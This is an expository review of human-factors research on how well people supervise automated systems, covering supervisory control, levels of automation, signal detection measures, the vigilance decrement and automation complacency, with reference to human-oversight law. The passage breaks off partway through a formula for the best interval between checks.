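# How well people supervise automated systems: human-factors evidence and what it means for the law on human oversight

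## What supervising automation involves and how performance is measured

In the control room of an automated chemical plant, computers hold temperatures, pressures and flows at their set values while an operator watches the displays. Nothing goes wrong on most shifts, but the operator has to notice when the automatic control stops working properly, and then call a more experienced colleague or take over by hand. The job is dull but high-stakes, and people don't always accept it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

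Pilots of modern aircraft and crews of nuclear power stations supervise automated systems. The EU AI Act relies on similar work when it requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have been measuring how well people do this work since the 1940s.

### The supervisor's job

In supervisory control, automation does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give a stricter definition from a two-day workshop of nine experts, in which the computer "itself closes a control loop" and human operators set the starting conditions, receive information from the computer and make occasional adjustments. To close a loop, the computer measures the state of the process, compares it with a target, acts on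 the difference and measures again without waiting for a person, as a thermostat does on a small scale. The workshop also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer turns a person's broad command into detailed actions or condenses complicated data for display. In both senses the person works through a computer, so much of what the supervisor knows about the process comes from what the computer displays.

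Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who chaired that workshop, later divided the job into six functions in a short essay, *Automation*: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For the plant operator, planning means deciding what the process should do today and within what limits. Programming means giving the computer those instructions, whether or not anyone writes code. The operator then monitors the process for long hours, and occasionally diagnoses a fault and decides to step in. Afterwards, the operator may change the settings or the plan based on what happened.

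These functions draw on different abilities. Monitoring takes sustained attention, diagnosis takes knowledge of how the process works, and intervention may take fast, practised manual skill. Someone can be good at one and poor at another, so a single score probably can't measure how good an overseer is. Sheridan didn't expect a single theory of supervision either, and compared modelling it to modelling "management".

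Supervising a task also differs from doing it. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment by Rabbitt in which people choosing quickly among ten responses corrected all of their own errors without being told when they had made one. Researchers know much less about how people detect a machine's errors. The paper also lists problems that earlier work found when people moved from performing tasks to supervising them: weaker awareness of what the system is doing, too much reliance on it, declining vigilance and biased decisions.

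### Levels of automation

How much the supervisor does depends on the system's design. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. A few levels up, the computer offers options, and then recommends one. In the middle, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and one level higher, it announces the choice in time for the person to stop it. Above that, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts on its own and may not inform the person at all.

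A single scale was a little crude, because a machine can do most of the analysis and none of the deciding. Sheridan and two colleagues later rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor rates high on analysis and low on choosing an action. The three researchers also proposed that designers judge a level of automation first by its effects on the workload, awareness, complacency and skill of the people involved, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Such models are useful enough as a vocabulary, but researchers still dispute whether they predict how operators behave in real plants.

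For oversight, the most important steps on the scale are those in the middle, where a person approves each action, watches with the power to stop it, or reviews it afterwards. A human oversees the system in all three cases, but the risks differ. In a hypothetical bank, software decides on loan applications. If an employee must approve each decision, doing nothing noticeably delays the loans, but the employee may approve decisions without reading them. If the software issues decisions unless the employee objects within an hour, inattention has no visible effect because the decisions go out anyway. An employee who reviews last month's decisions has time to examine them properly, but some applicants have already lost the house they wanted to buy.

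### Bainbridge's argument

After investigators found operator errors among the causes of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in the United States, managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places Bainbridge's five-page paper among the replies to those calls. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation meant to remove problems with the human operator may enlarge them.

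She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate whatever he can and leave them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. Operators get these tasks whether or not people are good at them. They also have to deal with the designer's own mistakes.

One task left to the operator is taking over when conditions become abnormal, but automation removes the practice this requires. Bainbridge cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators did it smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and swung back and forth around the target. Such skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators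 also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor responding to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation. These gaps matter more because a plant that needs a manual takeover probably has something wrong with it and is harder to control than usual.

The other task left to the operator is monitoring. Drawing on Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. The old remedy of making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic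 control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Her last premise would hold even for a supervisor who never tired. The owners installed the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person could, using more variables and more exact criteria. A person can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see why human judgement should determine which of its decisions to accept. From these premises she concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training people.

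The premises aren't equally secure. She states the half-hour limit too strongly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on how people keep watch, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which people still detected more than half of the signals at the end of watches of 80 minutes or longer, though they missed more than at the start. The last premise fits decisions that designers can specify fully and that come too fast for a person to follow. It is weaker when the supervisor has more time than the computer took, or knows something that the computer has no data on.

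Bainbridge reported evidence that complicates her case. In work by Ephrath and Young, overall control was better by hand for a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. So automation can help most where the person is busiest. She also named conditions under which the problem is smaller. Frequent alarms give operators regular practice, and a plant can shut itself down automatically where shutdown is simple and inexpensive. She thought human intervention was no use for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

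Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by November 2016 and judged that the problems it described were still unresolved. The citations show that the paper was influential but don't establish that it was right. An experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch describes, directly supports part of her argument. Operators detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation.

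### Measuring how well someone detects faults

To say that one operator detects failures "better" than another takes some care. Every time an overseer judges whether something is wrong, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Fault present | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer reports a fault** | hit | false alarm |
| **Overseer reports nothing** | miss | correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of real faults that the overseer reports. The false-alarm rate F is the share of normal cases that the overseer reports as faults. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so they add no further information.

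Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, explains both rates with one picture. Each case gives the overseer an impression of how fault-like it is. Real faults give stronger impressions on average, but the evidence is noisy, so the impressions from faults and from normal cases form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer reports a fault whenever the impression passes some threshold. Two numbers then describe the overseer:

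d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells faults from normal operation, and is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for someone who needs a lot of evidence before reporting a fault and negative for someone who reports readily.

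Suppose, with invented numbers, that two overseers each catch 80% of faults. The first raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases and the second in 50%. The first has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4, while the second has a d′ of about 0.8 and a c of about −0.4. A third person, who reports a random 80% of all cases without looking at them, also catches 80% of the faults, but his d′ is zero. All three have the same hit rate, so we can learn little about an overseer from the hit rate alone. Mackworth and Taylor objected to the usual measure for this reason as early as 1963, according to *The vigilance decrement*.

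The same ambiguity arises when performance changes. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an overseer starts a shift with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, and that hits fall to 60% by the end. If false alarms have fallen to about 3%, d′ hasn't changed. The overseer has only become more reluctant to report, and might need a reason to speak up. If false alarms have risen to about 24%, c hasn't changed. The overseer has become worse at telling faults from normal operation, and might need a rest or a better display.

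People easily confuse a change in sensitivity with a change in criterion. At a symposium in 1961, one participant described watchers who, with practice, made more correct detections and fewer false alarms, and he supposed that they had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent corrected him at the blackboard. A stricter criterion lowers both rates. When correct detections rise and false alarms fall, the two curves have moved apart, which is a gain in sensitivity.

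The theory has limits. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while, so hits and false alarms both fall. *The vigilance decrement* notes that this is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. Small counts also cause problems. An overseer who meets four faults in a year and misses one has a hit rate of 75%. Catching all four would make it 100%, for which z is infinite and the formula gives no usable answer. The theory's measures also cover only detection, so how long the person took, whether the diagnosis was correct and whether the intervention worked must be measured separately.

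### Laboratory tasks, simulators, field data and accident reports

Laboratory experiments are well suited to measuring d′, because the experimenter plants the faults and knows exactly how many there are. They can also vary one thing at a time, but they are less realistic, for example in how often faults occur. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 study by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose with it. People will therefore tend to have a higher hit rate in an experiment with many targets than they would where faults are rare. The three laboratory curves mentioned above come from tasks with about 30 signals an hour, far more than the supervisor of a reliable plant should see.

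Sheridan and Hennessy call experienced subjects essential for research on supervisory control, and warn that individuals differ in their style of operating. Results from volunteers who learned the task that morning may not apply to people who have done it for ten years. They could understate or overstate how well experts perform, because experts know what a fault looks like but may be less watchful after ten years of the system working fine.

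Simulators come closer to real conditions, because researchers can put trained crews in front of realistic controls and cause failures that would be too dangerous to cause in a real plant. This is expensive, and training the participants takes effort, so studies tend to be small. Bainbridge noted that researchers can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of. Crews in a simulator probably also expect trouble, so their alertness there would be something like a best case.

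Field data come from professionals doing their jobs, with their usual workload and real consequences. The researcher can't control what happens and often doesn't know the truth of each case. A fault that nobody noticed isn't in the log, so the misses, which matter most, are the hardest to count. The existing records may also be skewed. Bainbridge mentions that people who had collected figures on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, because staff may report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from.

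Accident reports provide the most detail. Investigators can reconstruct minute by minute what the displays showed and what the crew did, in conditions that would be unethical to create in an experiment. But nobody writes such a report when the supervisor catches the fault, so accident reports can show how supervision fails but not how often. People also interpret the causes of an accident differently. Some attributed Three Mile Island to the operators' mistakes, while the sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Jens Rasmussen, as Strauch recounts, saw a system that made such mistakes likely.

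Sheridan and Hennessy wanted researchers to take questions from real systems into the laboratory, then test the answers back in real systems. They also reported that the field had no established procedure for those tests.

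## Watching for rare failures over long periods

Research on watchkeeping began in 1943, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the question in the laboratory and found that people who watch for occasional targets detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement.

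### Mackworth's clock

Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a task in which a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one each second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the skip. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo gives about 12 in half an hour, so at most about one movement in a hundred was a skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

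Detection fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, which was most of the loss, and then declined slowly for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the fall drastic, but other laboratories have recorded larger ones. In two of the three curves in *The vigilance decrement*, detection fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Performance recovered fully for the people who took the half-hour break.

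Mackworth also tried to keep people alert during the two-hour watch. In one condition, they watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but detection rose sharply when the message arrived. In another condition, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned these watchers to be on high alert and expect more signals then, but the warning made no difference.

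*The vigilance decrement* summarises the same research differently. It lists the telephone call as an interruption that helped, and reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The two accounts probably differ only in how they classify the call, which both interrupted the watchers and urged them to try harder. The danger-zone warning urged effort without interrupting them, and it failed. That suggests the call helped mainly because it interrupted them, although the watchers heard the warning long before it was supposed to matter. Mackworth also found that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decrement.

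Later experiments showed that people respond more slowly during a long watch, as well as missing more signals. In 1958 Jenkins had people press a button whenever a light flashed while they also monitored a version of Mackworth's clock. As the watch went on, they responded more slowly to the light and missed more signals on the clock. Both changes were much smaller in a group that took a 30-second break every five minutes.

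### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overseer catches 85% of faults in the first half-hour of a shift and wrongly reports 5% of normal cases. In the last half-hour she catches 70% and wrongly reports 2%. Her misses have doubled, from 15% to 30%, mostly because she has become more reluctant to report. Her sensitivity (d′) has barely changed, from 2.68 to 2.58, while her response criterion (c) has risen from 0.30 to 0.76. A manager who looked only at the misses might wrongly conclude that she can no longer see the faults.

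Two papers from 1963 disagreed about whether the decrement comes from sensitivity or from the criterion. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory asked people to rate their confidence in their judgements, and concluded that the criterion becomes stricter while sensitivity holds. But hits did not fall in their experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that sensitivity (d′) fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where people had to choose between alternatives, so their readiness to report could not affect the score.

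Some of the disagreement came from differences between the tasks. When Jane Mackworth used occasional brighter flashes as targets, d′ fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. She later compared her smoothly moving clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one and found that d′ fell only on the smooth one. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed several dozen applications of the theory to watchkeeping. In almost all of them, a stricter criterion accounted for at least part of the decrement, and often for all of it. Where d′ fell significantly, it fell by around 20%.

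Raja Parasuraman and Davies tried to identify the tasks on which sensitivity (d′) falls, and distinguished simultaneous tasks from successive ones. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is on the display at once, as when the watcher has to spot that one of two gauges reads higher than the other. In a successive task, the watcher compares the display with a remembered standard, for example to spot that a single gauge reads higher than usual. Parasuraman and Davies concluded that sensitivity declines only when a successive task also has a high event rate, with a new item every 2.5 seconds or less.

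Parasuraman tested this in 1979 with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise. In the successive task, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder. Hits and false alarms fell over 45 minutes in all four combinations of task and speed, as they would if people were becoming more reluctant to report. Sensitivity (d′) fell only in the fast successive task.

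In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of the conditions, including many where the taxonomy predicted no loss. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55. Effect size here is the change in sensitivity divided by the leftover variation within people, so 0.73 isn't a loss of 0.73 in d′, and it is probably larger than a comparison between separate groups would give. Speed still mattered for some tasks. For successive judgements about physical features such as brightness, the predicted loss went from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. For simultaneous judgements about symbols such as digits, it rose to about 0.5. For successive judgements about symbols and simultaneous judgements about physical features, it fell slightly as the rate went up.

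Much of that evidence may be weaker than it looks, because watchers make so few false alarms. When watchers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target, their hit rate and false-alarm rate should both fall. But a false-alarm rate that starts near zero can barely fall, so the formula treats the drop in hits as a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2016 with a task in which people watched for the names of four-legged animals among other words. Some also saw lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the responses together. When they compared only responses to the four-legged animals and the lures, the criterion still became stricter but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

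Fraulini and colleagues objected that this argument ignores large parts of the older literature. The objection has some merit, because sensitivity (d′) fell in several early experiments even though participants made many false alarms. But Luna and colleagues found a similar pattern in a large 2021 data set, where only participants whose false-alarm rate was already close to zero seemed to lose sensitivity.

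Lapses of attention, which Jerison and Pickett proposed as a cause in 1963, can also distort the scores. The invented overseer has 85% hits and 5% false alarms while she is watching. If she looks away 18% of the time late in the shift and reports nothing then, her overall rates fall to about 70% and 4%. These rates give a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about 0.6, even though neither has changed while she is watching.

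Researchers can separate the three explanations by varying the strength of the signals. Someone who has become stricter needs a stronger signal before reporting it, and someone who has lost sensitivity responds less consistently to signals of medium strength. Someone whose attention lapses will sometimes miss even the most obvious signal. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found evidence of all three changes. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), later studies using it have found robust evidence only for a stricter criterion and for lapses.

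Someone overseeing a slow and reliable system is therefore more likely to adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a failure, or to have lapses of attention, than to lose sensitivity. Loss of sensitivity is more plausible where items come quickly and the person has to compare each one with a standard held in memory, as on a fast inspection line.

What an employer should do depends on the cause. If sensitivity has fallen, the employer can slow the stream of items or put a reference picture next to each one, so that nobody has to rely on memory. If the criterion has shifted, the overseer needs to know how often faults occur and how serious a miss would be, and to be confident that nobody will blame her for a false alarm. A better picture won't help much in that case. If she has stopped looking at the display, she needs shorter watches or something that draws her eyes back to it, because neither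 of the other remedies will help.

### Why performance falls

Signal detection theory describes the decline but doesn't explain it. People may adopt the stricter criterion because they start out expecting too many faults. They report too many at first, then cut back as they learn how rare faults are. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation. If he is right, part of the decrement is learning, and practice at a realistic fault rate before the watch should remove that part. But expectations can't easily explain why a half-hour break restores performance, since people presumably don't forget the fault rate that quickly.

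Joel Warm and his colleagues developed the best-known theory, which holds that watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention. This explains why breaks help and why See and colleagues found larger losses on more demanding tasks. People also often describe laboratory vigils as stressful and demanding, which fits the theory. However, Mackworth's watchers improved sharply when the telephone message came, although they had not rested. Extra motivation may make up for a shortage of attention for a while, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test unless someone can measure the supply independently.

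Underload theories hold instead that too little happens to keep a person alert. In an experiment that Bakan reported in 1959, people missed fewer signals when they had an extra job that kept them attentive. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) report in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* that two stimulants, caffeine and modafinil, substantially reduce the decrement without eliminating it. Mackworth's telephone condition is evidence against underload, because the extra job of waiting for a call made people perform worse. Boredom alone also doesn't easily explain why a demanding task would produce a larger loss than an easy one.

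Another account is that the watcher's mind wanders. Broadbent wrote in 1958 that after long observation a person's attention will wander for brief intervals. The recent evidence for lapses partly supports this, but a lapse in the data shows only that someone failed to respond, not that their mind had wandered. The theory also needs to explain why minds would wander more in the second half-hour than in the first. Mind-wandering also seems an unlikely explanation for the decrement in jumping spiders, whose detection rate in one comparison fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while that of humans fell from about 80% to 70%.

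Opportunity cost may explain why attention drifts. Time spent watching a display can't be spent on something else, and if watching brings no reward, the alternatives become more attractive. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes a version of this in which people disengage or start exploring when a task no longer seems useful enough. Opportunity cost explains why the telephone message could work at once, and why money might. But if it were the whole explanation, a strong enough incentive should stop the decline completely. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a real but modest effect, and argue that it can't reliably overcome the underlying limits on attention.

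None of these theories explains all the evidence, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes act at once, to different degrees in different situations. This seems right, since the decline itself is a mixture of changes. For example, wrong expectations can make someone require more evidence before reporting a failure, while boredom can make him look away.

### When faults are rare from the start

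People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even at the start of a watch. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and rest doesn't prevent it because it isn't due to tiredness.

Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment with the discs shows both this effect and the vigilance decrement. People became stricter when the larger discs were rarer. (*The vigilance decrement* describes this shift in the opposite direction, which doesn't fit its own data.) People also became slightly stricter as the task went on, especially when targets were rare, but their d′ did not change.

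It can even be rational to miss most rare faults. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. Take an invented overseer with a d′ of 2.5. When half of all cases are faults, her best criterion is zero, and she catches 89% of them. When 2% are faults, her best criterion rises to about 1.6, and she catches only 38%. In 1,000 cases she then makes about 15 mistakes, 12 of which are missed faults. If she had kept her criterion at zero, she would have missed only two faults but raised more than 100 false alarms.

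Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An expert with a d′ of 3.5 who followed the same rule would catch 96% of faults when half of the cases were faulty, but only 74% when 2% of them were. Real overseers don't calculate their criterion, and they may not settle on the best one. But anyone whose colleagues complain about false alarms will feel some pressure to flag fewer cases.

The calculation changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in safety work. At a prevalence of 2%, the best criterion returns to zero when a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. At one fault in 10,000 cases, a miss would have to be 9,999 times as bad. An employer who wants overseers to report doubtful cases therefore has to keep the consequences of a false alarm very minor for them, and probably has to remind them of this often. Some employers also plant test faults so that overseers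 see faults more often (discussed in a later section).

### Vigils outside the laboratory

Some researchers think that laboratory vigils exaggerate the decrement, because few jobs resemble watching a clock hand. Workers who monitor displays often get breaks, scheduled or unscheduled. They usually have other things to do, and experienced ones may know when trouble is likely. The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the decrement comes from the design of typical laboratory displays, which bore people and leave them with no sense of control.

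Sharpe and colleagues disagree. They cite a review of occupational research that found performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear and air traffic control settings. They also cite a study in which lifeguards' performance declined after five minutes. Experience reduced this decline but didn't eliminate it.

These findings are evidence that the decrement also occurs outside laboratories, but Sharpe and colleagues overstate the size of the effect. They report partial eta squared values above 0.70 and infer that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. Partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people, so it can be high even when time on task explains a small part of the total. Some of their other examples concern radiologists after overnight shifts and naval personnel who slept badly,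 but lack of sleep is a different problem from watching for too long.

In a more direct test, people had to notice threat warnings during a simulated drone mission of about half an hour, and their detection declined as it does in ordinary vigilance tasks. In a follow-up, people who detected a threat could destroy it with the mouse, and the decline disappeared. So the decline in laboratory studies may come partly from giving people nothing to do about what they find.

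In a later two-hour simulation, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones after about an hour of training. They handled several small jobs at an easy pace, about two a minute in total. In one job they counted green diamonds on a map. In another they authorised or refused a weapon strike after checking whether the software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones. The software gave correct advice 86.7% of the time for some students and 60% for the others.

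The students' accuracy at the diamond task was unsteady in the first hour but mostly held up in the second. Their strike decisions got worse, especially with the less reliable software. The strike accuracy of students using that software was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined for the next hour and then recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest point, between 90 and 105 minutes, it was almost two standard deviations below where it started. The students may have made a final effort because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes.

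Hancock's side can point out that the decline came later than in a typical laboratory vigil and was largely absent on the easier job. Warm's side can reply that it still occurred on the harder job, even though the students had several things to do. The recovery at the end seems to reflect motivation, which fits poorly with the idea that attention is a supply that runs out. The workload was also low, at about 36 on a scale of 100, so the task doesn't seem exhausting enough to use up anyone's attention quickly.

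A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence about oversight is that the software made frequent errors. Even the better software was wrong in about one case in eight, while the overseer of a reliable system might wait weeks for an error. The students, who were not air force personnel, made only seven to nine decisions of each kind in every 15 minutes, so a few mistakes could change the curve a lot. The results support the claim that long supervision can impair difficult judgements, but they can't show how often an experienced operator would miss a failure that happens once a month.

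Simulator studies of automated driving have found a similar loss of alertness in drivers taking back control from the car. Researchers often measure alertness by how long a driver takes to respond to an emergency, but that time also includes understanding what has happened and deciding what to do. A slow response is therefore weaker evidence of a vigilance decrement than a missed hazard would be.

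Laboratory vigilance tests may exaggerate how quickly performance declines, particularly for people who can move between tasks and act on what they see. But the tests probably also make watching easier, because targets appear often. An operator who sees no faults for months has less reason to expect one and gets almost no feedback on whether she would notice it.

### Breaks, feedback and other remedies

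Breaks have the clearest support. Half an hour away from Mackworth's clock restored performance completely, and in Jenkins's experiment a half-minute break every five minutes made a large difference. McCormack found in 1958 that people responded faster after an interruption, and that a longer interruption helped more. An employer can't take an exact schedule from these results, because the tasks were simple and the people were not working eight-hour shifts. But the results suggest that a break should come within the first half-hour or so, before most of the decline in performance has occurred, and that a short break is much better than none.

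Rotation applies the same idea to a team. Someone who moves from watching a display to a different job every half-hour gets a break from monitoring without stopping work. The evidence for this is more indirect. Sharpe and colleagues list structured rotation among the measures that researchers still need to compare with attempts to improve people's attention. They also report that there are no agreed standards, based on vigilance research, for how long anyone should monitor continuously. Rotation has a drawback when the person taking over doesn't know what the system has been doing.

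Feedback reduced or eliminated the decrement in Mackworth's experiments, but it is hard to provide at work. The experimenter knew when the pointer had skipped and could tell the watcher at once. An employer often doesn't know that a fault occurred, especially if the overseer missed it. The overseer would then hear mostly about false alarms, which could make them more reluctant to report faults.

Researchers have tested many other remedies. Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies from about the previous ten years and sorted their methods into 18 kinds. The methods included fines for errors, an observer sitting behind the person, naps, exercise, meditation, tart cherry juice and electrical brain stimulation. Prendez judged breaks, caffeine, sugary drinks, chewing gum and meditation the most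 sustainable, meaning that people could keep them up without outside support.

That is a judgement about convenience, and an employer can't use the review to tell which methods work best. Prendez excluded studies without significant findings, so every method on the list looks successful, and he did not compare effect sizes. Chewing gum is listed because of a single study with 13 participants. About 71% of the studies took place in controlled laboratory settings, and nearly all used standard attention tests. Someone who responds faster to a dot on a screen after chewing gum for 25 minutes may not be any better at noticing a failing pump six hours into a night shift.

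## Reduced checking and loss of awareness when automation is reliable

Mackworth's watchers had little to do except watch, but most supervisors have other work too. When a system runs well, they come to trust it and reasonably turn their attention to that other work. They then check the system less often, so what they know about it goes out of date.

In a hypothetical waterworks, software controls the chlorine dose, and the operator monitors it while also answering the phone and scheduling repairs. In her first week she checks the chlorine reading every ten minutes, so her latest figure is five minutes old on average. After six months without a fault she checks every two hours, and the figure is an hour old on average. She never decided to neglect the chlorine, but if the dosing pump sticks, she will probably find out late and then have to work out what has happened since her last check.

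A supervisor shows what researchers call automation complacency if she checks the system less than the risks warrant and so misses failures or finds them late. She is out of the loop if she has lost the awareness or skill she needs to take over. The two problems often occur together, but a supervisor can watch a display all day and still be out of the loop because she doesn't understand what the software is doing.

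### Attention moves to other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people, none of them pilots, spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They managed the fuel and corrected the drift of a moving marker by hand, while an automated routine detected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

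The researchers defined the routine's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), reports that people detected over 70% of the malfunctions when they monitored the systems by hand, but substantially fewer once the automation took over and they had the other two jobs to do.

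When monitoring the automation was their only job, people detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. So they were able to recognise the failures, and probably missed them in the other condition because they were attending to the marker and the fuel. A supervisor with no other duties might still not stay alert through a whole shift. The sessions lasted half an hour and contained many malfunctions, while real watches are longer and failures rarer, so the vigilance decrement and low prevalence are more likely to impair detection.

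This experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor. It is therefore better evidence that people stop checking a predictable system than that they stop checking a reliable one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment on the effect of reliability itself. People noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

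Merritt and colleagues also describe eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the display of the automated process. Two groups of researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this didn't eliminate complacency. People can still be thinking about another task when the display is directly in front of them.

According to Gouraud and colleagues, some real systems fail only once in 10 million hours of use, which no experiment can reproduce. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tried to get closer with two studies of people doing a flight task by hand. They examined how complacency varies with the system's reliability, the complexity of the monitoring, and the operator's trust and experience. In an earlier dissertation, Bailey (2004) concluded that complex tasks and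 long experience may severely impair people's ability to notice unexpected states in a highly reliable system, which is a problem for employers who hope experience will offset complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, also found complacency in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice can't overcome it.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long the aid worked before it failed. Failures changed people's trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did. If this also holds at work, someone who has seen the system make a mistake will check it more carefully for a while. Supervisors of very reliable systems rarely see mistakes that would prompt them to do so.

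Some people may also be more prone to complacency than others. A MITRE (2021) paper on the complacency literature describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system, managed fuel and did a tracking task. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had simply shifted their attention from the automation to the manual tasks, their tracking should have been better. Complacency scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday mental lapses, so the complacency questionnaire may have picked out people who are inattentive in general.

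Merritt and colleagues wrote new questions specifically about monitoring automation when busy. Among 475 people recruited online, the answers correlated with how often people said they would check a system in imagined situations (|r| = 0.42). That leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained, even though both measures are self-reported. An employer would need much better evidence before using such a questionnaire to choose overseers.

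### When checking less is reasonable

It can be sensible to check a reliable system less, because every check takes time from other work and most checks find nothing when failures are rare. A waterworks operator who ignored her phone to watch a steady chlorine reading would be doing her job badly. So a drop in checking on its own isn't evidence of complacency.

A missed failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. Some researchers infer complacency only when an error has occurred, but Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by the result it is supposed to explain. Two operators might check equally often, but only one might miss a failure because it happened between checks. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers have to work out how often an ideal supervisor would check, and call people complacent only if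 they check less often.

The calculation is fairly simple when failures come at random and every check reveals any failure. The best interval between checks is then

T = √(2k / λC)

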